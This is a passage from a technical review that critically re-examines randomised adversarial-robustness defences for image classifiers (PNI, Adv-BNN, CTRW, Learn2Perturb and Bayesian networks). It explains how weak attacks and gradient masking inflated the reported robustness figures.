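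Results for larger networks are more mixed. The table gives accuracy under PGD-7 for four depths of ResNet and for three versions of ResNet-20 with more channels per layer.

| Network | Adversarial training only | PNI-W, noise on | PNI-W, noise off | Noise off, against adversarial training only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 39.1% | 45.9% | 31.6% | −7.5 |
| ResNet-32 | 42.1% | 43.5% | 35.3% | −6.8 |
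| ResNet-44 | 40.8% | 48.5% | 39.6% | −1.2 |
| ResNet-56 | 40.1% | 46.3% | 41.6% | +1.5 |
| ResNet-20, 1.5× width | 42.0% | 46.7% | 38.4% | −3.6 |
| ResNet-20, 2× width | 43.1% | 46.1% | 39.1% | −4.0 |
| ResNet-20, 4× width | 46.1% | 49.1% | 43.8% | −2.3 |

(The 31.6% for ResNet-20 is the paper's own slight variation on 31.45%.)

ResNet-56 is the only case in which the PNI-trained weights beat the baseline without noise. About 1.5 points of its 6.2-point gain remain with the noise turned off, and masking by test-time noise can't explain that part. But the baseline is a little suspicious, because the plain ResNet-56 scored below the smaller ResNet-32 and ResNet-44, and a stronger baseline could erase so small an advantage. On MNIST, adversarial training alone reached 94.75% under PGD, and all three PNI networks in the CVPR supplement by Rakin and colleagues scored slightly lower without noise,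 between 93.81% and 94.55%.

Larger networks also depend less on the noise. Switching it off lowers accuracy by 14.3 points on ResNet-20 but only 4.7 on ResNet-56 and 5.3 on the widest network. This fits Jeddi and colleagues' finding that PNI's noise shrank close to zero on a larger network.

Rakin and colleagues noticed the drop, asked whether the randomness was merely weakening the attack, and answered that it was not. They also published histograms showing that PNI narrows the spread of the first layer's weights, which they took as a sign that the noise acts as a regulariser, meaning that it discourages overfitting. The narrower spread may well be a regularising effect, but the scores with the noise off measure the robustness of those weights directly, and that robustness fell on six of seven networks.

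### The case against gradient masking

The argument that PNI does not rely on gradient masking uses the five warning signs, black-box attacks and longer runs of PGD. PNI passed the checks that compare one white-box attack with another, since FGSM was weaker than PGD and raising the perturbation limit eventually reduced accuracy to zero. As the earlier example showed, noise that gives no protection can also pass those checks, so the other evidence matters more.

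Rakin and colleagues ran a transfer test with two ResNet-18s, one trained with plain adversarial training and the other with PNI-W. The PNI network had 75.1% accuracy on adversarial images made using the plain network, and the plain network had 75.2% on images made using the PNI network. They took these similar accuracies to mean that the noise does not weaken PGD. But the comparison changes two things at once, because the noise is in the target in the first case and in the source in the second. The test lacks a control in which a second plain network attacks the first. If the first network's accuracy on those images had been 70%, the noise in the PNI network would have weakened the attack by about 5 points, and the published results would be the same.

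The supplement describes another black-box test, which used AlexNet, an older image network, as the substitute. The attack lowered the plain network's accuracy by only 2.6 points and PNI-W's by 1.9, drops too small to compare the two. In this test, PNI-W's clean accuracy was 85.0%, lower than the 87.5% from plain adversarial training, although the paper's main claim is that PNI improves accuracy on both clean and attacked images.

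The defence's most impressive result was against ZOO. On 200 test images, ZOO succeeded close to 80% of the time against the plain ResNet-18, 69.6% with noise on layer outputs, 57.7% with noise on weights and 50.0% with both. But ZOO magnifies any noise in the scores, as noted earlier, so its success rate would have fallen whether or not the noise protected the network. Suppose the score varies between draws with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the two points ZOO compares are 0.002 apart. The estimated slope then has a random error of about 7, however small the true slope is. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), which re-examines published defences, notes that attacks using only scores or only final labels generally do badly against randomised defences.

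The C&W results are mixed. On ResNet-18, the average L2 distortion needed to fool the network rose from 2.39 to 2.62 with PNI-W, but on the widest ResNet-20 it fell from 1.97 to 1.95. The attack took only ten gradient steps in each round of its search. Rakin and colleagues wrote in the preprint that a larger distance could mean either a more robust network or a failed attack.

### Why more steps do not replace averaging

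Their last argument was that if PNI owed its gain to inaccurate gradients from a single noise draw, an attack with enough steps should eventually break it. On ResNet-18, accuracy under PGD levelled off by 40 steps and did not fall further at 100, where PNI was still ahead of plain adversarial training.

Running PGD for many steps does not necessarily cancel the errors caused by noise, even though each step uses a new draw. PGD takes only the sign of each gradient, moves by a fixed amount and clips the result at the limit, so later steps replace the effect of earlier ones.

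In the earlier example with a linear loss, one draw gives the right sign 58% of the time. With steps of 2/255 and a limit of 8/255, a colour value that starts at the original image has nine possible positions. It drifts towards the harmful end, but a wrong sign keeps knocking it back, and after a while the two effects balance. If p is the chance of a correct sign, each position is then more likely than its less harmful neighbour by a factor of

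$$\frac{\pi_{k+1}}{\pi_k} = \frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{0.58}{0.42} \approx 1.38$$

Averaging over the nine positions gives 47% of the attainable rise in loss, and no number of further steps will improve on that.

| Attack | Gradient computations | Share of the attainable rise in expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 7 steps, one draw each | 7 | 24% |
| 20 steps, one draw each | 20 | 39% |
| 40 steps, one draw each | 40 | 45% |
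| 100 steps, one draw each | 100 | 47% |
| 500 steps, one draw each | 500 | 47% |
| 20 steps, 25 draws each | 500 | 94% |

This made-up defence offers no protection, yet the one-draw attack has almost stopped improving by 40 steps, as it did on PNI. Using the same 500 gradient computations for averaging does twice the damage, because averaging raises the chance of a correct sign from 58% to 84%.

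Smaller steps would also help. With steps a tenth of the size, a colour value would need many wrong signs in a row to move far from the limit, and several hundred one-draw steps would reach about 93%. Rakin and colleagues don't mention reducing the step size for their longer runs. Real networks are not linear, so the exact figures won't apply to them, but a plateau in accuracy is not enough to show that the gradients were good.

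Neither version of the paper nor the CVPR supplement reports an EOT attack. This is surprising, because Rakin and colleagues define the problem correctly, as a wrong estimate of the true gradient from a single sample, and dismiss earlier random defences for that reason.

Jeddi and colleagues later reported that PNI kept 48.65% accuracy under EOT with 80 draws, which looks far better than the ImageNet results from Popovic and colleagues. But the ImageNet results resemble the original noise-off test. At the 4/255 limit, PNI-W with one scale per layer was ahead of the network without noise on clean images (82.0% against 78.1%) but 6.4 points behind it under EOT. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-20 with PNI-W was also ahead on clean images but 7.7 points behind with the noise off. The data, networks and training all differ, so the match could be a coincidence, but one would also expect it if PNI amounts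 to a weaker form of adversarial training with noise hiding the weakness. *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (Eustratiadis et al., 2022) similarly attributes the white-box robustness of PNI and its successors largely to a rough loss surface that is hard for gradient attacks to climb.

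## Adv-BNN and other learned distributions over weights

PNI relies on attacked images to keep its noise from shrinking. Adv-BNN also adds a term to the loss that directly discourages the noise from shrinking. Liu, Li and colleagues (2018) took this term from Bayesian statistics in *ADV-BNN*. A Bayesian neural network starts with a prior, a probability distribution over plausible weights before training, and updates it with the training data to get a posterior. Nobody can compute the exact posterior for a large network, so variational inference fits a simpler distribution as close to it as possible.

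### The objective and its prior term

Every weight in Adv-BNN has its own Gaussian, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ that training fits through the reparameterisation trick. Having two numbers per weight doubles the number of parameters. Training minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\;\max_{\|\delta_n\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{w}\big[L(w,\,x_n+\delta_n,\,y_n)\big] \;+\; \frac{\beta}{N}\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

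The first term is ordinary adversarial training with an average over draws of the weights. In the second, N is the number of training images, q is the fitted distribution over weights and p is the prior, a Gaussian with mean zero and the same standard deviation σ₀ for every weight. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far q is from p. In strict variational inference, β is 1, but Liu and colleagues allow smaller values because the full term can be too strong for a small dataset or a large model.

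For a single weight, the divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}_i = \log\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma_i} + \frac{\sigma_i^2+\mu_i^2}{2\sigma_0^2} - \frac12, \qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}_i}{\partial \sigma_i} = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma_0^2} - \frac{1}{\sigma_i}$$

The part with μ is ordinary weight decay. The slope with respect to σ is negative whenever σ is below σ₀, so this term pushes a small noise scale back up, more strongly as the scale nears zero. On its own, the term would bring every σ to σ₀.

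The classification loss usually pulls the other way. Suppose that small noise on a weight adds ½cσ² to that loss, where c is the loss's curvature in the direction of the weight. The two pulls then balance at

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} = \frac{1}{\sigma_0^2} + \frac{Nc}{\beta}$$

With σ₀ = 0.1 and 50,000 training images, a weight that has no effect on the loss keeps noise of 0.1. A weight with a curvature of 0.01 ends at 0.041 if β is 1, and at 0.014 if β is 0.1. So the prior prevents the noise from vanishing, but most of the remaining noise is in the weights that affect the loss least. The designer also has to choose β and σ₀ by hand. Liu and colleagues report that the randomness causes little or no loss of accuracy if both settings are suitable.

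The Gaussians are independent of each other. Liu and colleagues chose independence because it is simple and fast, but they admit that it describes a convolutional network poorly, since weights in the same filter seem to be highly correlated.

### What Liu and colleagues reported

Adv-BNN classifies an image by averaging the class probabilities from several draws of its weights. On ImageNet-143, a set of 64 × 64 images in 143 classes, 10 to 20 draws were enough. STL-10 has larger images (96 × 96 pixels) but only 5,000 for training.

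| Dataset | Defence | Clean accuracy | PGD, smaller limit | PGD, larger limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (0.035 and 0.07) | Adversarial training | 80.3% | 31.1% | 10.3% |
| | Adv-BNN | 79.7% | 45.4% | 18.6% |
| STL-10 (0.035 and 0.07) | Adversarial training | 63.2% | 27.4% | 7.0% |
| | Adv-BNN | 59.9% | 37.6% | 21.1% |
| ImageNet-143 (0.01 and 0.02) | Adversarial training | 48.7% | 23.0% | 7.5% |
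| | Adv-BNN | 47.3% | 39.3% | 24.6% |

(A limit of 0.035 is about 9/255, slightly above the usual 8/255.)

These gains are much larger than PNI's. A Bayesian network without adversarial training was no more robust than an ordinary one. Attacks made on either of those two networks also transferred to the other, where they did about 85% as much damage as direct attacks.

Liu and colleagues correctly defined the attacker's objective as the loss averaged over draws of the weights. But their PGD used one new draw per step, in both training and testing. They argued that the noise in the gradients would cancel over many steps, and found that accuracy barely changed between 20 and 1,000 steps. Rakin and colleagues made the same argument for PNI. The argument is weak in both cases because an attack that uses one draw per step can level off early.

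*Non-Determinism in Neural Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes another network that learns a distribution for each weight. The paper's rationale is that the attacker's gradients are random, so they may not carry over to the next draw of the weights. The obvious counter is for the attacker to average gradients over many draws.

### Zimmermann's re-test

Zimmermann (2019), in *Comment on Adv-BNN*, ran the averaged attack on STL-10, using the code and trained models that Liu and colleagues had released. He first reproduced their results on that dataset, then replaced the single gradient at each attack step with an average over several draws, which is effectively EOT. All attacks ran for 150 steps, after which further steps did not help, and the Bayesian networks averaged 40 draws for each prediction. He also changed the ordinary network's training settings to get a stronger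 baseline, and trained a new Adv-BNN on images from the averaged attack.

| Defence on STL-10 | Clean accuracy | 0.035, one draw | 0.035, averaged | 0.07, one draw | 0.07, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, retuned | 53.9% | 30.6% | – | 10.8% | – |
| Adv-BNN | 59.9% | 37.6% | 30.3% | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Adv-BNN trained on the averaged attack | 53.2% | 38.2% | 31.2% | 31.2% | 13.4% |

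(The baseline has no noise, so averaging would not change its scores. The 31.2% for one draw at 0.07 may be a misprint. It repeats the figure in the column just to its left, and it would mean that doubling the limit cost only 7 points.)

Adv-BNN's original lead came from a weak attack and a weak baseline. At the 0.035 limit, the lead was 10.2 points. Strengthening the attack by averaging the gradients removed 7.3 points and retuning the baseline removed another 3.2, which left Adv-BNN 0.3 points behind. At 0.07, the lead was 14.1 points. The better attack removed 12.5 and the better baseline 3.8, which left Adv-BNN 2.2 points behind. The weak attack accounted for more of the lead, but correcting it alone would have left Adv-BNN ahead of the old baseline by 2.9 points at 0.035 and 1.6 points at 0.07.

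Retuning made the baseline more robust but lowered its clean accuracy by 9.3 points, so Adv-BNN now matches it at the 0.035 limit while classifying 6 points more clean images correctly. A fairer comparison would be with an ordinary network that has the same clean accuracy as Adv-BNN, 59.9%. Nobody trained one, but linear interpolation between the old and new baselines gives a rough estimate that it would score 28.5% at 0.035 and 8.3% at 0.07. Adv-BNN did slightly better, with 30.3% and 8.6%, but these gains are much smaller than those Liu and colleagues reported.

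The version trained on the averaged attack beats the retuned baseline by 0.6 and 2.6 points, but its clean accuracy is 0.7 points lower. Zimmermann thought this small advantage might come from the choice of training settings. With 8,000 test images, the first difference could easily be due to which images were chosen, but the second probably isn't. The comment reports no repeated training runs, so the second difference could still be ordinary variation between runs.

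The re-test covers one dataset and one small network. Zimmermann left out CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-143 because of problems in the published code, so he did not run the averaged attack on the datasets where Liu and colleagues claimed their largest gains. He also doesn't give the number of draws per step. But the burden of proof is on those who propose a defence, and most of this one's gain disappeared on the only dataset he could test.

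### The claim that Bayesian networks have no gradient to follow

Liu and colleagues found that a Bayesian network needs adversarial training to be robust, but a separate line of theory suggests that it shouldn't need this training. Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) argue in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* that the loss gradient averages to zero over the posterior in an idealised limit.

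The argument is about the data manifold, the thin surface that real images occupy in the space of all possible pixel values. Its assumptions are unlimited data and a network large enough to fit them perfectly.

1. The loss is then zero everywhere on the manifold. It doesn't change along the surface, so any gradient must point away from it.
2. For any network that fits the data, another network fits them equally well and has the opposite gradient away from the surface, because the data do not constrain what happens there.
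3. If the prior doesn't favour either network, both have the same posterior probability, and their gradients cancel in the average.

The third step needs more than the existence of a matching network for each one, since the probabilities must also balance over the whole posterior. Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, describe the earlier result as a conjecture on this point and prove it for a special case. They assume infinitely wide networks, which behave like Gaussian processes, and a manifold that is a flat subspace. In the simplest version, the average prediction at an image x is a weighted sum over the training images, in which each term depends on the dot product of x with a training image:

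$$m(x) = \sum_i a_i\, g(x\cdot x_i), \qquad v\cdot\nabla m(x) = \sum_i a_i\, g'(x\cdot x_i)\,(v\cdot x_i) = 0$$

The direction v points straight out of the subspace, so its dot product with every training image is zero, and so is the slope.

A zero slope at the original image gives an attack that starts there no direction to follow, but adversarial examples may still exist nearby. Suppose the average margin at a distance d from the surface is 3 − 4,000d². The slope at d = 0 is zero, as the theorem requires. At d = 0.031, within the usual limit for CIFAR-10, the margin is −0.84 and the classifier is wrong. FGSM would fail on this image, but PGD from a random starting point would succeed because the slope is zero only on the surface. Bortolussi and colleagues' own plots for a small synthetic problem show nonzero slopes away from the surface.

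In the simplest version above, the protection would be real in directions out of the subspace, because adding any multiple of v to x leaves every dot product unchanged. But the formula for actual wide networks also depends on the length of x, which does change. Real image data also don't lie in a flat subspace, and real networks have finite width. FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so a tiny gradient can be enough for the attack if its sign is right, as both papers acknowledge.

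In the first paper, Carbone and colleagues attacked Bayesian networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures, changing each pixel by at most 0.1 and using 250 draws of the weights per gradient. One network had weights drawn by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a slow method that comes close to the exact posterior. On MNIST, its accuracy was 97.0% under PGD and 96.0% under FGSM, but only 85.0% when every pixel moved up or down by 0.1 at random. Random changes lowered accuracy more than either gradient attack in three of the four cases. They took this as support for the theorem, but it is also one of the five warning signs of gradient masking.

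Bortolussi and colleagues also tested ZOO, and it too was less effective on Bayesian networks than on ordinary ones. But if the average gradient is zero, ZOO's estimate of it will also be close to zero, so ZOO cannot find the adversarial examples that the theorem still allows.

### The rebuttal

In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) examined the published code behind these claims and found that numerical errors caused much of the vanishing gradient. Very large class scores caused an overflow that set the gradient to exactly zero for many images. The code also applied the softmax (the function that turns scores into probabilities) twice, which shrinks gradients further.

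After they fixed these errors, the HMC network's robust accuracy on MNIST fell from the reported 97.0% to 2.2% under PGD-40, with clean accuracy of 95.9%. The variational network's fell from 93.8% to 0.07%. Their table of corrected scores doesn't give the perturbation limit. Their other MNIST tests use 0.3, three times the 0.1 used by Carbone and colleagues. If the corrected scores also use 0.3, the larger limit would account for some of the fall.

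Their own experiments avoid that doubt by comparing Bayesian and ordinary networks under the same attack. PGD ran for 40 steps with ten draws per step, and the Bayesian networks averaged 100 draws for each prediction. On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255, a ResNet-18 with variational inference on its weights had 94.8% clean accuracy and 5.3% accuracy under PGD. Accuracy under PGD was 4.2% and 5.2% for two other approximate methods, and 4.7% for an ordinary ResNet-18. On MNIST, an HMC network had 0.6% accuracy under attack, against 1.1% for its ordinary counterpart. HMC is too slow for large networks, so they could use it only on a network with about 100,000 parameters.

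Feng and colleagues argue that the theorem does not describe the networks people can train, though they do not dispute it in its infinite limit. Their result agrees with what Liu and colleagues saw in 2018, but it concerns Bayesian networks without adversarial training, so it does not settle how robust Adv-BNN is.

One of their technical points does bear on Adv-BNN. When a classifier averages its probabilities over draws, they recommend attacking the loss of that average, instead of averaging the gradients of the separate losses as Carbone and colleagues did. If p_t is the probability that draw t gives the true class, the recommended gradient is

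$$-\nabla\log\Big(\frac1T\sum_{t} p_t\Big) = \sum_{t} \frac{p_t}{\sum_s p_s}\;\nabla\big(-\log p_t\big)$$

This is still an average of the separate gradients, but each draw's weight is proportional to p_t. If one draw gives the true class a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, the first has nine times the weight, so the attack concentrates on the draws it has not yet fooled. Adv-BNN predicts from averaged probabilities, but Zimmermann's attack weighted all draws equally, so even his lower scores for Adv-BNN may be too high.

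### Constrained trainable random weights

Ma, Dong and Xu (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness through Random Weight Sampling*, use a firmer method to stop the noise from shrinking. Their design, Constrained Trainable Random Weight (CTRW), multiplies the values entering one layer by random weights with a learned mean and standard deviation. If the standard deviations add up to less than a lower limit after a training step, the program adds an equal share of the shortfall to each.

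Ma and colleagues derive the lower limit on the total noise from the idea that an attack fails when the gradients on two draws point in different directions. Under their approximations, this amounts to keeping the two sets of random weights dissimilar. The limit is roughly 1/a, where a is a positive constant that the designer chooses. It guarantees dissimilar weights with a probability of at least F(−a), where F is the cumulative normal distribution. F(−a) is always below one half, and for a = 1 it is 16%. They concede that this looks like a weak guarantee and rely on experiments to justify it. They also derive an upper limit to protect clean accuracy, but their training algorithm enforces only the lower one.

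A design meant to make gradients differ between draws of the weights is mainly a defence against attacks that use one draw, because an attacker who averages over many draws doesn't need any two gradients to agree. The results for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 suggest that the design mostly protects against the one-draw attack.

| Attack | No noise | Trained noise, no limit | Fixed noise scale | CTRW |
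|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 81.8% | 83.6% | 82.6% | 83.7% |
| FGSM | 56.7% | 58.9% | 65.2% | 66.5% |
| PGD-20 | 52.2% | 54.6% | 67.8% | 69.5% |
| AutoAttack | 47.7% | 55.0% | 72.0% | 73.6% |

Without the limit, trained noise adds only 2.4 points under PGD-20, as one would expect if the noise had shrunk. With the limit, it adds 17.3 points, but a fixed noise scale already adds 15.6, so learning the scale adds less than 2 points here. The papers on PNI, Learn2Perturb and WCA-Net had not made this comparison.

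The attacks also rank in the wrong order. AutoAttack does the most damage to the network without noise and single-step FGSM the least, but against CTRW the order is exactly reversed. A one-step attack beating an iterative one is the first of the five warning signs. This probably happened because of how Ma and colleagues ran the attacks. They drew the random weights once, used that draw for every step, and then drew new weights for the prediction, so more steps fitted the image more closely to weights that the prediction didn't use. The attacks on PNI and Adv-BNN had at least used a new draw at each step.

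Ma and colleagues tried that too, in *Supplementary Material for Adversarial Robustness through Random Sampling under Constraints*, under the name EOT. They retrained the model and let PGD take one new draw per step, without averaging. The gain over the baseline fell to 6.8 points, and accuracy was 13.4 points lower than for the original model. These two figures don't quite match the main results, and imply an accuracy of either 59% or 56%. Ma and colleagues explain the drop by saying that new draws during the attack may bring its gradients closer to those at prediction time. An attacker can also take new draws, so the lower accuracy is the relevant one, and averaging over several draws per step could reduce it further. Without adversarial training, CTRW kept 3.4% accuracy under PGD-20.

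*Adversarial Robustness via Deformable Convolution with Stochasticity*, a later paper by Ma, Huang and colleagues, moves the randomness into deformable convolution, whose filters can read from shifted positions. They chose this design partly because random defences can be sensitive to their noise settings, which makes them hard to transfer between datasets.

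## Learn2Perturb, a learned noise scale for each feature

Learn2Perturb keeps PNI's adversarial training and adds a reward for noise, which Jeddi and colleagues hoped would stop the shrinkage they had seen in PNI. They presented it at CVPR in 2020. It adds Gaussian noise to the network's activations, and every element of a layer's output has its own noise scale θ:

$$\tilde v_j = v_j + \theta_j\,\eta_j, \qquad \eta_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

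Learn2Perturb's ResNets add noise to the output of each block, a pair of convolutions, just before the ReLU. With standard dimensions, a ResNet-20 has about 86,000 noise scales, nearly a third of the number of ordinary parameters, while PNI has 20. Each scale belongs to a fixed position in the image, so the noise can be stronger in the middle than at the edges.

PNI scales its noise to the spread of the weights, but θ is an absolute size. This gives training a second way to weaken the noise. If the values entering a noise layer double while θ stays the same, the noise is half as large relative to them.

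### Two alternating updates

The network trains without noise for the first 20 epochs (passes over the training data) to give the weights a good starting point. Training then alternates between two steps.

The first step updates the weights W and leaves θ fixed. PGD-7 generates attacked images, the noisy network classifies both these and the clean images, and the loss L gives the two halves equal weight. With a learning rate of λ, the update is ordinary gradient descent:

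$$W \leftarrow W - \lambda\,\nabla_W L$$

The second step holds the weights fixed and updates each θ using the same loss plus a regulariser, a term that rewards larger noise:

$$g(\theta) = -\frac{\sqrt{\theta}}{\tau}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \max\Big(\theta_{\min},\;\; \theta - \lambda\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\gamma}{2\tau\sqrt{\theta}}\Big)$$

The last term comes from the slope of the regulariser. Jeddi and colleagues set γ to 0.0001 in all their experiments. Because √θ is in the denominator, this term raises small scales faster than large ones. The lower limit θ_min keeps a large step from taking a scale to zero or below, where the formula is undefined. They give no value for θ_min.

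The number τ weakens the regulariser as training goes on. It is a harmonic sum, 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, with one term for each epoch since the noise began. (The formula in the CVPR supplement divides by zero, but this is evidently the intended sum.) It grows more and more slowly, reaching 2.9 after 10 noisy epochs, 5.2 after 100 and 6.4 after 330, when training ends.

Suppose a scale is 0.04, the learning rate is 0.1 and the classification loss would rise by 0.001 per unit of extra noise. Ignoring momentum, the classification loss lowers the scale by 0.0001. In the first noisy epoch, τ is 1 and the regulariser raises the scale by 0.00025, so the scale ends the step at 0.04015. By the 83rd noisy epoch, τ has reached 5 and the regulariser adds only 0.00005, so a scale of 0.04 would fall to 0.03995.

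The learning rate also falls during training, from 0.1 to 0.01 after 150 epochs and to 0.001 after 250. In the printed algorithm, it multiplies only the classification gradient, as in the formula above. But Jeddi and colleagues also write the regulariser as part of a single loss, in which case the learning rate would multiply both terms. If the code follows the single loss, the regulariser ends up about 6 times weaker relative to the classification loss than when the noise began. If the code follows the algorithm, the 100-fold fall in the learning rate outweighs the weakening that τ is supposed to provide, and the regulariser ends up about 16 times stronger.

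Jeddi and colleagues say that alternating the updates lets both sets of parameters train fully. But the θ step in their algorithm uses the weights from before the weight step, so the two steps are almost the same as updating everything at once. They also report no comparison that keeps the regulariser but drops the alternation, so the regulariser alone could be why both sets train fully.

Learn2Perturb appears to stop θ from vanishing. In a plot of the average noise parameter during training, its curve grows and then levels off, while PNI's falls close to zero. The curves are in different units, though, since one parameter is relative and the other absolute. A better comparison would show the size of the noise relative to the activations.

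### Noise that ignores the data

The Learn2Perturb-R variant drops the classification gradient from the second step, so only the regulariser changes θ and the images have no influence on the noise. Scales that start equal stay equal, and they all follow a curve that depends only on the starting value, γ and the training schedule, which are set by hand.

The variant still achieves most of the gain in robust accuracy under PGD-7:

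| Network | Adversarial training only | Learn2Perturb-R | Learn2Perturb |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 39.1% | 50.2% | 51.1% |
| ResNet-56 | 40.1% | 53.3% | 54.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 43.9% | 53.3% | 56.1% |

Noise that does not depend on the data accounts for 9.4 of the 12.2 points that Learn2Perturb gains over plain adversarial training on ResNet-18, and for about nine tenths of the gain on the two smaller networks. Ma and colleagues later found a similar result for CTRW, where a fixed noise scale gave nearly the same robustness as a learned one.

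Learning the scales from data helps more clearly on clean images, where it adds 2.5 to 2.8 points. The regulariser alone can never lower the scales, but Jeddi and colleagues suggest that the classification gradient reduces the noise where the network can't tolerate it, which fits these results.

### Results under the attack used in training

The full ResNet-18 comparison also includes PNI and Adv-BNN models that Jeddi and colleagues trained for it. The final column shows accuracy under EOT with 80 draws per step.

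| Defence | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD-7 | EOT, 80 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 43.1% | 0.1% | – |
| Adversarial training | 85.5% | 52.5% | 43.9% | – |
| PNI | 87.2% | 58.1% | 49.42% | 48.65% |
| Adv-BNN | 82.2% | 60.0% | 53.62% | 51.19% |
| Learn2Perturb | 85.3% | 62.4% | 56.06% | 53.34% |

(Jeddi and colleagues don't name the network for the EOT test, but ResNet-18 fits the other figures best.)

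Under PGD-7, Learn2Perturb beats PNI by 6.6 points and Adv-BNN by 2.4, with almost no loss of clean accuracy compared with plain adversarial training. Its reported leads over PNI are similar on seven smaller or narrower networks, although the table of those results repeats 54.62% in six entries.

On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, Jeddi and colleagues say that Learn2Perturb is ahead at limits up to 8/255 and roughly level with Adv-BNN beyond that. The approximate figures that Eustratiadis and colleagues took from these results are less favourable. Learn2Perturb has about 50% accuracy on clean images and 26% under PGD, compared with 58% and 27% for Adv-BNN and 61% and 22% for PNI. If those readings are right, Learn2Perturb is 4 points more accurate than PNI under attack but 11 points less accurate on clean images.

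The tests use the same PGD attack that the networks trained on, with the same limit, seven steps and step size of 0.01. A high score therefore shows that training worked against this attack, but it is much weaker evidence of robustness to a stronger one.

### What averaging 80 draws established

The EOT test improved on the original evaluations of PNI and Adv-BNN, which used only one draw per step. Eighty draws remove most of the error from randomness at a single point. In the earlier linear example, they would raise the chance of moving a colour value the right way from 58% to 96%.

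Averaging lowered Learn2Perturb's accuracy by 2.7 points, Adv-BNN's by 2.4 and PNI's by 0.8. Learn2Perturb is still 9.4 points above plain adversarial training, which averaging doesn't affect. So at this number of steps, inaccurate gradients from single draws explain only a small part of Learn2Perturb's lead.

But Jeddi and colleagues changed only the number of draws. They give no separate step count for the EOT attack, so it presumably also took seven steps. At 0.01 per step, a colour value reaches the 8/255 limit on the fourth step and needs seven to cross from one end of its range to the other. If the first few steps go the wrong way, the attack has few steps left to reverse direction. Even Mądry and colleagues' network, which has no noise, lost another 4 points when they increased the attack from seven steps to twenty. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 steps in their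 attacks on other defences, continuing until the attack stopped improving.

Averaging the gradient over more noise draws can't make up for too few attack steps. As Eustratiadis et al. point out, averaging gives a better gradient at the current image but no information about the gradient at nearby images. If the expected loss is itself bumpy, the attack may need many steps even with a perfect gradient at each one. Eustratiadis et al. later attacked a Learn2Perturb ResNet-18 with 100 steps and reported 20.5% accuracy.

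The 2020 paper already contained a reason for doubt. Jeddi and colleagues ran transfer attacks between the defences, including some with images made on a plain adversarially trained network. That network has no noise, so the target's noise can't interfere with the gradients. On these images, Learn2Perturb did worse than PNI:

| Target | ResNet-18, own gradients | ResNet-18, transfer | ResNet-20, own gradients | ResNet-20, transfer |
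|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNI | 49.4% | 68.0% | 45.9% | 58.3% |
| Learn2Perturb | 56.1% | 65.6% | 51.1% | 56.8% |

Learn2Perturb goes from leading by 5 to 7 points to trailing by about 2, mostly because its clean accuracy is lower.

The transfers in the other direction fit the same explanation. Images made on the Learn2Perturb ResNet-18 left the plain network with 70.4% accuracy, while images made on PNI left it with 67.1%. Attacks made on Learn2Perturb were weaker, as expected if its noise spoils the gradients more. Transfer attacks also depend on how similar the two networks are, so this evidence is suggestive at best. I'd still give it more weight than the white-box lead, because high accuracy under PGD-7 can come from either real robustness or a failed attack.

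### Why the C&W attack failed

The paper's most striking results come from the C&W attack. The attack's confidence setting, κ, sets how far the wrong class's score must exceed the true class's for the attack to count as a success. At κ = 0, a tie is enough. Jeddi and colleagues ran the attack for up to 1,000 iterations at five values of κ and reported the remaining accuracy.

| Confidence κ | Adversarial training | PNI | Adv-BNN | Learn2Perturb |
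|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 66.9% | 78.9% | 83.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.0% | 66.1% | 78.1% | 84.0% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 34.0% | 65.1% | 76.4% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 16.0% | 49.1% | 66.5% |
| 5 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 16.0% | 34.8% |

At κ = 0, C&W lowers Learn2Perturb's accuracy only from 85.3% to 83.6%. But this version of the attack has no limit on how much it can change an image, so it should succeed on every image, as it does against the network with adversarial training alone.

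The attack fails simply because it makes the smallest change it can, which leaves the image only just past the decision boundary, the line where the wrong class overtakes the true one. That is enough to fool a network that always gives the same answer for the same image. But a random network draws new noise when it classifies the image again, and the scores shift slightly. An image that was barely misclassified on one draw can easily be classified correctly on the next.

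If the image lay exactly on the average boundary, the network would still misclassify it on about half of new noise draws. Learn2Perturb was fooled much less often than that, probably because C&W normally tries many changes and keeps the smallest one that has worked so far. With a noisy network, a change may work because of one lucky draw.

Suppose the true class leads by 2 on average and the noise in that lead has a standard deviation of 1. The network then misclassifies the image on only 2.3% of noise draws, but over 100 attempts there is a 90% chance that it does so at least once. The attack records that attempt as a success and may then look for a smaller change. When the network classifies the recorded image again with newly drawn noise, it is right 97.7% of the time.

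Suppose the attack requires a wrong-class lead of 5. A lucky draw might contribute 2 points, but the wrong class must then lead by 3 on average, and a new draw will undo that lead only about once in 700 tries. The margin must be large compared with the noise in the scores, and a small one like κ = 0.1 makes hardly any difference.

PNI's accuracy falls from 66.9% to 0.8%, so nearly all of its apparent resistance came from this effect. Learn2Perturb's accuracy also falls steeply but is still 34.8% at κ = 5, and Jeddi and colleagues concluded that it far outperforms the other defences at every setting. A simpler explanation for its higher accuracy is that its scores are noisier, because a noisier network needs a larger κ before the attack's results survive a new draw, whether or not the noise protects it. The networks may also produce scores on different scales, so the same κ can be a large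 margin for one and a small margin for another.

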